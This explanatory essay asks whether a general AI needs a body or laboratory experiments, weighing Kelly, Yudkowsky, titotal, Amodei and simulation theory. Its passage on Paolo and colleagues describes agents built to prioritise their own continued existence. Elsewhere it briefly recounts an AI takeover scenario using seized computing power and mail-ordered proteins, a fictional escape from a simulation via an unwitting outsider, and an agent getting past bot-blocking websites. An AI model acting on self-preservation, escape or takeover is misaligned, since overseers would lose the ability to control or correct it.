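# Whether a general AI needs a body and real-world experiments to advance technology and understand people

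## The question and the ideas it rests on

A general AI is a system that can learn and reason across most of the tasks people can do. Since the first computers, engineers and philosophers have disagreed about what such a system would need besides data and computing power. Some think it must have a body, or at least a way to try things out in the real world. Some think it could not understand people without living among them. The disagreement matters to developers, who have to decide how much to let an AI act in the real world.

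Suppose engineers train an AI inside a sealed simulation. It has a simulated body and has spent the equivalent of many years stacking blocks, mixing liquids and building machines under whatever physics its programmers wrote. It has never received a measurement from outside or met a person. Its makers now ask it to design a better battery than any on sale, and to say whether people would want it.

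Designing the battery is a technology problem. The AI knows a great deal about simulated materials, but the battery has to work with real ones, including electrodes that swell and crack and electrolytes that break down. Could the AI learn enough to produce something new that works if it can't mix a test batch? The same question applies to an AI that has never seen a simulation but has read every battery paper ever published. Outside the sealed world, by contrast, robots and AI already run experiments around the clock, some of them on battery chemistry, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

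Whether people would want the battery depends on things like whether drivers would accept a heavier car for a longer range, and how much parents would worry about a fire in a phone left under a pillow. People judge such things partly from their own experience of cars, money and worry, which the sealed AI lacks. It might design an excellent battery but be very bad at predicting who would buy it, or the reverse, so knowing whether it can advance technology does not tell us whether it can understand people.

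Somebody also chose to seal the AI off from the world. Opening the seal would let it test its cells and interview drivers, but would also let it do damage. What benefits the restriction rules out, and what it protects, is a policy question, though the answer depends on how much an AI can learn without contact.

### Bodies, symbols and agents

Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied because it can sense that it has bumped into a chair leg and turn. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) stressed that an embodied robot's actions immediately change what it senses next.

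Virtual embodiment means having a simulated body in a simulated world. A jointed figure that learns to walk in a physics simulator through a few million falls has it, and so does the battery designer. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, yet they also speak of virtual embodiment for agents in physics simulations. The distinction between physical and virtual embodiment matters because a skill learned in simulation often works less well on a real machine, a loss of performance that engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

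Grounding, which is harder to define, is the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, through the senses, action or some other causal link. A dictionary alone has no grounding because it explains words only with other words. If a thermometer is wired to a computer so that the number stored under "temperature" rises when the room warms up, that one symbol is connected to something outside the machine. Ma and Narayanan ask for values that are consistent and causal, tied to things that exist independently of the symbols. They take the term from Stevan Harnad, who set out the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. A body is one way to get grounding, but people disagree about whether it is the only way and how much grounding text alone can supply.

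A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. A neural network is a program with a very large number of settings that training adjusts. Given "the phone died because its battery was", a language model assigns a high probability to "empty" or "flat". Developers usually train it further on images, people's feedback or tasks. They also use language models as user simulators, which play the part of human users, to train or test other systems.

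An agent is an AI system that chooses actions, sees their results and acts again. Ma and Narayanan imagine one that senses and acts all day without a body. It is a language model on a server that stores its memory in files and can write its own software tools. Its task is to make a set amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes and data processing, build small web services that charge for access, compare what each line of business earns and expand the best one. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the agent onto websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

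### Having a body, acting and running experiments

People often run these three properties together, perhaps because human beings have all of them. Machines can have them separately.

A surgical robot under direct remote control has a body, with arms and instruments, but a surgeon controls every movement. For that reason, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots run by AI, puts such machines at level 0 of 5, the lowest level on its scale of robot autonomy. A factory arm that replays a stored path is at level 1. It moves without a person at the controls, but it learns nothing from the welds it makes.

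An AI's ability to act comes from the system around the model, not from the model's intelligence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system with four components, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that determines what information it receives, which commands it can issue and what needs approval. E is the environment in which the commands take effect, and U is the user or institution on whose authority the system works. A very capable model cannot act if its harness only prints text on a screen, but even a weak model can do a lot if someone gives it passwords. Zhu and Cai also point out that a convincing simulated world may contain no agent.

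To run an experiment, a system must set some variable on purpose, measure what follows, and be able to use the result. An agent can act without doing this. One that books flights and answers email changes the world hundreds of times a day, but it may learn nothing by doing so.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a system that could do this without a body. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In such a laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. The task was to find cheaper mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 wrote batches of recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells each, and a program rejected any recipe the robots could not physically carry out. The robots mixed the liquids, incubated them and measured how strongly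 they glowed, which indicated how much protein they had made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and wrote the next batch. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory's procedures.

GPT-5 sent out instructions and got back a table of numbers, much like a customer who posts samples to a testing firm, so calling the laboratory's robots its body would be a stretch. The link between model and equipment is also getting easier to change. Zhu and Cai report that in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which agents could discover and operate many different programmable devices. With such a layer, the same model could switch between quite different instruments within a day.

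### Watching the barometer and moving its needle

An experiment can show what happens when someone changes something, which even a good set of records may not show. The standard illustration is a barometer, which measures air pressure. Someone who writes down the needle's position and the weather every day for some years will find that low readings go with rain. If it rains on 30 days in 100 overall, but on 80 of every 100 days with a low reading, the diary is an excellent basis for forecasts. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of rain is still 30 in 100.

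Watching the needle is observation. Pushing it is an intervention, which means setting a variable oneself instead of watching what value it takes. Statisticians have a notation for the difference:

- P(rain | low reading) = 0.8 is the probability of rain on days when one *finds* the needle low.
- P(rain | do(low reading)) = 0.3 is the probability of rain when one *puts* the needle low, and it equals plain P(rain).

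*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses the barometer to make a further point. If the weather and the reading are the only variables considered, the diary is equally consistent with the weather moving the needle and with the needle moving the weather. Pushing the needle once and seeing no change in the weather rules out the second explanation.

Researchers draw such stories as causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a slightly fuller graph for the barometer, with one arrow from air pressure to the reading and another to the storm, but none between the reading and the storm. The reading and the storm are correlated only because air pressure causes both, which is called confounding.

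Interventions are easy to get wrong. An experimenter might check the true air pressure each morning and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match. Low readings would still go with storms, because the experimenter's choices depend on the air pressure. The encyclopedia's remedy is to let a randomizing device choose the setting. An intervention can also affect the outcome without acting through the variable under test. For example, patients given an ineffective drug may recover faster because taking any pill cheers them up. A proper intervention must therefore be independent of the other causes at work and affect the outcome, if at all, only through the variable under test. This definition doesn't mention people or hands. The encyclopedia says explicitly that some human actions count as interventions because of their place among the causes, not because humans perform them.

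Suppose an AI has records from a hundred battery factories, in which cells with a certain additive last longer. The additive may work, or the best-run factories may just happen to buy it. The AI is doing passive learning, which means learning from data that others collected, with no choice over what they observed. It cannot ask one factory to leave the additive out for a month. Records can still sometimes settle such questions, under conditions that theorists have worked out exactly.

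### From Turing's two routes to language models

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, considered whether to give a thinking machine a body in his 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. He imagined replacing a man piece by piece with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", all controlled by an enormous computer some distance away. Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, recounts that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine but rejected it as too slow and impractical. Turing proposed instead to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, and suggested trying games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He had doubts about language learning because it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". The paper was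 not published until 1970.

In the version that people read, Turing (1950) suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it, without worrying too much about whether it had legs or eyes. One could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He said he did not know which was right and that both should be tried.

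Researchers mostly took the abstract route. According to Brooks, work on games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of the field's first decade. Even the robots relied partly on abstract reasoning. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, constructed a model of them, and then used the model to plan. It worked extremely slowly, in rooms that its builders had specially arranged.

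Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the opposite approach. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output are not enough. His slogan was that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should keep looking at the room instead of consulting a description of it.

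The robots followed the slogan literally. Herbert wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. The part of its program that found cans sent no signal to the part that moved the arm. It drove the robot until a can was in front of it. The arm program began to search when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Genghis, a one-kilogram walker with six legs, crossed rough ground with no central record of where its legs were.

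Turing had proposed teaching English to a machine with sense organs, and in 1948 he doubted that a machine could learn a language without them. Developers later trained language models without sense organs or bodies to produce fluent English, using enormous amounts of text. Roboticists have since combined the two approaches in models that use what they learned from text and images on the web to control a robot's movements.

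By late 2026, language models work as agents that browse the web, edit software, delegate to other agents and operate laboratory equipment. General models also control robots that carry out multi-step tasks from plain-language instructions, but the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* found no evidence of robots doing this unattended for long periods across a broad range of work.

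## Whether technology can advance by thought without new experiments

The sealed AI with the battery problem can't mix a test batch, but it can keep thinking for as long as it has electricity. In essays from 2008, Kevin Kelly and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much progress it could make that way. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thought that intelligence cannot replace missing measurements, and that most measurements take time. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute to prepare for smarter-than-human AI, thought that people learn so little from their measurements that a much better mind might need very few.

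### Kelly against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) responded to a scenario from the Singularity Institute in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier brings the proteins, which, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly imagined such an AI arriving on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He thought the scenario confused intelligence with work, and he used "thinkism" for the idea that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough.

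He argues in part that an AI would lack necessary data. It could read every biology paper and still not know how cells age, because nobody has made the measurements that would show it. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, the huge machine that smashes particles together so detectors can record the debris.

Even if the AI has a laboratory, experiments on living things still take days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which still grow and react at their normal speed.

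Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. If existing records already contain the answer, slow cells don't matter. If the answer is missing but takes a second to measure, only the lack of equipment delays the AI.

Kelly expected AI to speed up science, hoped the gain would be large, and thought an AI would ask questions that no human would. He denied only that discoveries would follow at once. In 2017 he went further and, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, called the predicted rise of superhuman AI a myth. His argument about thinkism doesn't depend on that later claim, because in 2008 he thought smarter-than-human machines were probably possible.

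### Half a megabyte from the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about a civilisation that has very little data and a lot of time. Its people are human, with an average IQ of 140 on today's scale. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1.005 seconds. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit of information.

After about five hours, observers notice that the message roughly repeats every 16,384 bits. They infer that it is a grid with 512 cells of 32 bits in each row. The stars stop after 256 rows. The full message takes about seven weeks to arrive and contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, the size of a small photograph.

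The scientists then have ten years to think, and two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step as each cell follows a simple rule. The scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and have them predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit what their inventors have already seen.

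The first 128 bits of a second grid are enough to disprove the leading automaton theories. When a third grid arrives ten years later, physicists have to make major changes to their equations. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. The story's best-known claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. This superintelligence is Bayesian, meaning that it spreads probability over many hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in.

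He accepts that there is a limit. One new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose every hypothesis predicts either 0 or 1 as the next bit, and those that predict 1 have a total probability of q. With probability q the bit is 1, and the observer discards the other hypotheses, which hold 1 − q. With probability 1 − q the bit is 0, and the observer discards q. On average the observer discards

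q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals one half. A bit that the observer could already predict with 90 per cent confidence eliminates only 0.18 on average.

Each ideal bit halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits can pick out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The 4,194,304 bits of one grid could in principle pick out one among 2^4,194,304 possibilities, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Yudkowsky qualifies this by noting that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

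Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It gives shorter programs more weight and updates all of them at once. No real machine could do this, and Yudkowsky uses it only to show how far human reasoning falls short of the theoretical limit.

The story supports Kelly more than its moral suggests. After ten years of thought, a planet of geniuses is left with two theories and uses new data to choose between them. The humans turn out to be living in a simulation run by aliens. At the end they get onto the aliens' internet, read physics papers about the aliens' experiments, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The escape takes three alien days, which is half a billion years for the humans. They accomplish an enormous amount by thinking, but their technology still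 depends on the aliens' experiments and on an alien's physical work.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives a real example of a little data being enough. In one study, half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of data. But they had presumably seen pictures of him before, and picking him out of a thousand familiar faces takes only about ten bits. No one who had never seen him could have drawn his portrait from those 42 pixels. Researchers trying to work out an unmeasured reaction inside a battery are more like people who have never seen him.

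### What three frames of an apple leave open

*Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, replies to the apple claim. The physicist grants that, from two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, the AI could notice that points near the middle have moved further than points near the edge, and that patterns have vanished on one side and appeared on the other. It could guess that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would let it guess that the object's speed is changing.

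After that, additional frames quickly become less useful. Once the AI is confident that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. In titotal's comparison, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on provides hardly more information than a toy camera.

The deeper problem is that many laws fit the frames. The apple may fall because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or it may appear to fall because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Objects may carry some unseen property like electric charge, or may speed up unless something stops them. Unlike these explanations, the attraction of masses requires the AI to posit an object that it can't see, about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

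Even an AI that guessed that masses attract each other would have to find out how the force depends on distance. In Newton's theory, the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, but over a one-metre drop near the Earth's surface it changes by only about three parts in ten million, which is too little for any webcam to measure.

Could the AI watch two apples attract each other instead? Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. With G = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, the force between them is

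F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.01) / 0.25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The figure in titotal's post is roughly ten times too small, apparently because titotal did not divide by 0.1 kg, so the post's later results are wrong too. Left alone in a vacuum, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, rather than five days. In ten seconds each would move about 13 ångströms (a little over a billionth of a metre), rather than one ångström.

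Even with the correction, a webcam couldn't detect the attraction between the apples. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 13 ångströms is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the attraction between the two apples. Averaging over any number of videos might not help either, since two apples side by side could alter the airflow in a way that draws them together.

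Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects on Earth in the 1790s, but as titotal says, nobody could do this experiment by accident. Cavendish needed special equipment. He used a ball of about 160 kg, which pulls 1,600 times as hard as an apple at the same distance, a torsion balance (a hanging rod that twists when something pulls on its ends), and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

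General relativity is even harder to infer. The observations that favoured it over Newton's theory included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and a bending of starlight near the Sun by less than a thousandth of a degree.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would have relativity under consideration, whereas titotal attacks the claim that the AI would think relativity fairly likely. The stronger claim is the one that matters for technology, because a sealed AI might list forty possible reasons why an electrode cracks, including the true one, and still not know which coating would prevent it.

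### Short laws and long pictures

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim have answered that a few images contain far more information than the basic laws of physics. By one guess, the laws could be written as a program of less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold a couple of megabytes, some 2,000 times as much. They say a reasoner close to the ideal would use all of that data, including the shadows, the reflections in a water drop and the way the grass bends, whereas titotal's AI behaves more like a clever student solving a mechanics problem.

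The reply is that a law of gravity does not predict any pixels by itself. To predict the picture, a hypothesis also has to specify that there is a camera, how it turns light into numbers, that it stands on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. These linking assumptions could take far more bits to specify than the laws. Solomonoff induction counts the bits for both, so it might assign a higher probability to a clumsier law with a simpler link to the image. For example, "Things on screen drift downwards at a growing rate" is poor physics, but it predicts the apple's motion and takes very few bits to specify.

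Defenders reply that the linking assumptions might still fit into a megabyte, and that a longer video showing sky and ground would supply plenty of data. That may be so, but the video's total size is the wrong measure because, as Yudkowsky himself says, a bit doesn't help determine a quantity it doesn't correlate with. Nearly all the bits in a picture of an apple describe its skin and the light on it. They might reveal quite a lot about optics, but hardly any depend on whether gravity weakens with the square or the cube of the distance.

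Some defenders also doubt that Newton's theory should be favored at the outset. They suggest that general relativity may be just as simple to a mind familiar with curved geometry. Einstein, however, already knew the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. These gave him reasons to consider curved space and time that three video frames would not provide.

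titotal has the stronger argument in this exchange, although the example is extreme. As titotal also says, no developer will build an AI that has seen only three pictures. The sealed battery designer that has read every battery paper is in a far better position, because those papers report thousands of experiments that people designed to isolate one variable at a time. It could still lack a measurement it needs.

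### How far faster thinking speeds up a project

Now give the AI its laboratory, so that only Kelly's argument about time remains. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which an AI speeds the thinking up. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some parts can run faster. Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop, five for reading, calculating and designing and five for making and testing cells. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast cuts the first five years to 18 days, but the project still takes just over five years. Here p = 0.5, so S cannot exceed 2 however fast the AI thinks.

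| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Whether technology can advance without new experiments depends almost entirely on p, which differs from field to field. It is close to 1 in mathematics but might be very small for a drug against ageing.

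The formula assumes, however, that better thinking leaves the experiments just as they were. *Think Twice* objects to exactly this. A higher intelligence, it suggests, might get from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find. If good choices make the experimental part k times shorter, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s).

With p = 0.5, s = 100 and k = 10, the project runs 18 times as fast, and the ten-year battery takes under seven months. If k is 100, as the ratio of a thousand to ten would suggest, it takes about five weeks. The speedup is no longer limited to a factor of 2, but it now depends on how large k can get, and *Think Twice* presents its ratio only as a possibility.

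Experimental time depends on how many rounds must follow one another and how long each round takes. If a laboratory runs a thousand tests side by side for a year, cutting them to ten saves money but no time. OpenAI's protein project with Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. An AI that was better at choosing mixtures might have needed only three rounds, and researchers can measure this skill at choosing experiments.

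*Think Twice* also proposes ways to shorten each round, for example by making experiments tiny. A scientist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall the tower's 56 metres, and a grain takes about 0.0045 seconds to fall a tenth of a millimetre, so the small version is about 750 times as fast.

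Shrinking an experiment on falling objects saves time because a shorter fall takes less time, but a smaller dish does not make a living cell age sooner. Engineers can heat batteries to wear them out faster, but they then have to show that heat does the same damage as years of ordinary use, which requires some batteries that have been used for years.

*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as evidence that the pace of discovery can change, and roughly estimates that innovation ran three or four times as fast then as before. This is weaker evidence than it seems that thinking alone can speed up innovation, because governments spent heavily on wartime research, and the money paid for reactors, test flights and rocket launches as well as scientists' salaries.

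### Amodei, Silver and Sutton between the two

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He proposes asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes, more intelligence does little for a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow.

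His AI has similar abilities to the one in Yudkowsky's story, but it is not cut off from the outside world. It has no body, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, runs as millions of copies, and can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them carried out and invents new ways to measure things, not a tool for analysing data.

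He often agrees with Kelly about what holds such an AI back. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics. He also uses Kelly's example of particle physics, and doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better than today's except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. But unlike Kelly, he thinks intelligence will, over time, find ways around the limits other than the laws of physics, for instance by developing a test in a dish that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

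He guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments must follow others and researchers need a certain number of rounds to learn what they cannot deduce. Under the extended formula, even if thinking took no time, a tenfold speed-up would require everything else, from growing cells to treating patients, to take no more than a tenth of the time that all of biology takes now.

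Amodei believes this mainly because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of biology's progress, and that researchers could often have made them earlier. His favourite example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a defence system in bacteria. He writes that biologists had known of the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. *Think Twice* makes a similar argument from older examples. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, had no equal for about 1,400 years.

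These cases show that people overlook things, but they are weaker evidence that thought alone would have found them. In the 1980s biologists had seen odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA but did not know what they were for. In 2007 an experiment that infected bacteria with viruses showed that the sequences were part of an immune system, and more laboratory work followed before anyone could use that system to edit genes. A cleverer biologist might have done the experiment in 1990 and saved many years, but somebody would still have had to do it. The cases are also chosen in hindsight from ideas that worked, and nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that would have failed their first test.

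David Silver and Richard Sutton are closer to Kelly on missing data. Silver led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data cannot contain the theorems, technologies and breakthroughs that lie beyond present human understanding. An AI that learned only to reason as people did centuries ago would inherit their mistaken physics. To correct it, the AI would have to act, see what happened and revise its ideas. Silver and Sutton therefore expect AI to learn mostly from its own experience, and to go well beyond human abilities by doing so.

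Experience in this sense can be fast, and it need not be physical. An AI can use a proof-checking program to find out within moments whether a theorem holds, so mathematics can advance at a computer's pace. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug, however well an AI designed it, still has to go through real trials, and they say this delay might limit how fast AI could improve itself.

Amodei has since become more definite about dates. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) turned from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) said that such AI is likely if capability keeps growing with computing power for another year or two. In September he predicted that AI could help to cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). By November, in a clip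 quoted in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), he was saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade.

The November remark comes from a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, and it leaves out some of the essay's caution. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 timeline started only once powerful AI existed. If that takes one or two years and the biology takes five to ten, the total is six to twelve years, so "less than a decade" requires things to go fairly well. In 2024 Amodei also thought that some rare cancers might persist and that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse.

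Clinical trials are the hardest step to fit into Amodei's five to ten years. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect shows it sooner, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Trials can be that fast when a disease strikes within weeks. For a treatment meant to prevent something decades later, researchers would need an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome. To establish that a sign is reliable, they have to follow people until the outcome arrives, unless old records already contain both. Amodei notes in a footnote that medicine might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it yet.

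## Whether understanding people requires a body

The sealed AI also has to predict whether people would want its battery. It can partly calculate this from price and range. It is harder to understand a parent who won't let a child sleep with a phone under the pillow, regardless of the accident statistics. An AI that understood her would at least predict what she does and give the right reason for it. Some people would also require it to know what her worry feels like, and much of the argument about bodies comes from confusing these two requirements.

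Most arguments about whether a body is necessary concern intelligence or thought in general, so they need some adapting before they apply to understanding people.

### A body is necessary

One can put the case in four steps:

1. Language leaves out much of what one has to know about people.
2. A system with nothing at stake cannot care what is true or what matters to anyone.
3. Nobody can understand fear, fatigue or embarrassment without having felt something like them.
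4. Only a body can supply the missing knowledge, the stake and the feelings.

So a system without a body cannot understand people.

*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) gives the best examples of what language leaves out. "A person smiling" suggests happiness, but that is the describer's interpretation. Giving the angle of the corners of the mouth is more exact, but unwieldy and still incomplete. Tan and Jaiswal also say that any explanation that a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm.

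Sentences do leave things out, but the banana example counts against the claim that understanding people requires a body. The shopper relies on what happened in other people's stomachs, so somebody had to have a body, but not necessarily the shopper. Having a body also doesn't settle what a smile means, since a person who sees it up close still has to guess.

Cameras and microphones can supply some of the information that text leaves out. Ma and Narayanan answer the objection that digital signals carry too little information by citing the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, according to which one can reconstruct a signal exactly from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a compact disc's 44,100 samples per second can capture every audible tremor in a frightened voice, though a listener still has to know what the tremor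 means.

In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models tend to make things up, and are hard to get to behave as people intend, because they lack "care". A deer that misjudges the ice falls through it, but a chatbot has nothing at stake when it is wrong about ice. The researchers want agents that learn continually from the world and give priority to their own continued existence and their ties to people. They think such agents would learn why truth matters, but accept that they would still need oversight.

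Paolo and colleagues consider the systems that recommend posts on social media closer to this ideal than language models are. Such a system has a clear goal, to hold people's attention, and it survives only if it meets that goal. It learns almost entirely from how people respond, so it adapts to each of them. They write that, at its best, using it resembles dealing with a considerate friend, though it can also feed an addiction.

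A recommender system has no body in the ordinary sense, so if it really is close to the ideal, stakes and constant contact can be enough to understand people without one. It is also poor evidence that having a stake leads to caring about people. It may predict very well that someone will watch another video at two in the morning, but its goal doesn't depend on whether she is glad of it the next day. A con artist also has plenty at stake, and he understands his victims well enough to rob them without caring about them. A stake can also cloud judgment, which is why courts keep judges away from cases in which they have one.

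Ma and Narayanan agree that an agent needs some ranking of better and worse states. They see survival as just one very difficult, long-running goal, and think a digital agent could have another that is equally demanding. They seem right about motivation, but an agent pursuing revenue would learn about the worried parent only as far as its revenue depended on her.

### Feeling as a way of knowing

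The claim about fear, fatigue and embarrassment draws on simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed. According to this theory, people predict what others will do by using their own minds as a model. To predict what a friend will do, a person pretends to have the friend's beliefs and wishes, decides what to do on that basis, and expects the friend to make the same decision, without acting on it herself.

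Goldman's favourite evidence came from a question that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a taxi to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Asked who would be more upset, about 96 per cent of people said Tees. Hardly anyone has learned a law relating how narrowly people miss a flight to how upset they are, so Goldman thought that people imagine missing each flight and notice which feels worse.

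Theory-theory, the rival view, holds that people understand others by using learned knowledge about minds, much as they use a rough knowledge of physics to catch a ball. In a well-known test, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it. When asked where he will look for it, younger children point to where the chocolate is now. According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), children learn to handle false beliefs between the ages of three and four. The test is consistent with both theories, because a theory-theorist can say that the child has acquired the idea of a false belief, and a simulation theorist can say that she has become better at setting aside what she knows herself.

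In 1992 Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols suggested a way to test whether people predict others' behaviour by simulation or by theory. If people run their own decision-making to predict others, they should predict even strange behaviour correctly, because the same machinery produces the behaviour and the prediction. Stich and Nichols cited an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it back, while those who had simply received one wanted $1.96. People who only hear about the experiment don't expect such a gap, which suggests that they are relying on a faulty theory. Simulation theorists replied that people who hear only a brief description imagine the wrong things. Anton Kühberger and colleagues also had trouble reproducing Langer's result. Goldman, Stich and Nichols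 all later accepted mixtures of simulation and theory.

Simulation theory describes how human beings understand one another. Even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't rule out other ways of understanding people. To prove that simulation is necessary, one would have to show that learned theory fails somewhere, however good it is, and none of the evidence above shows that.

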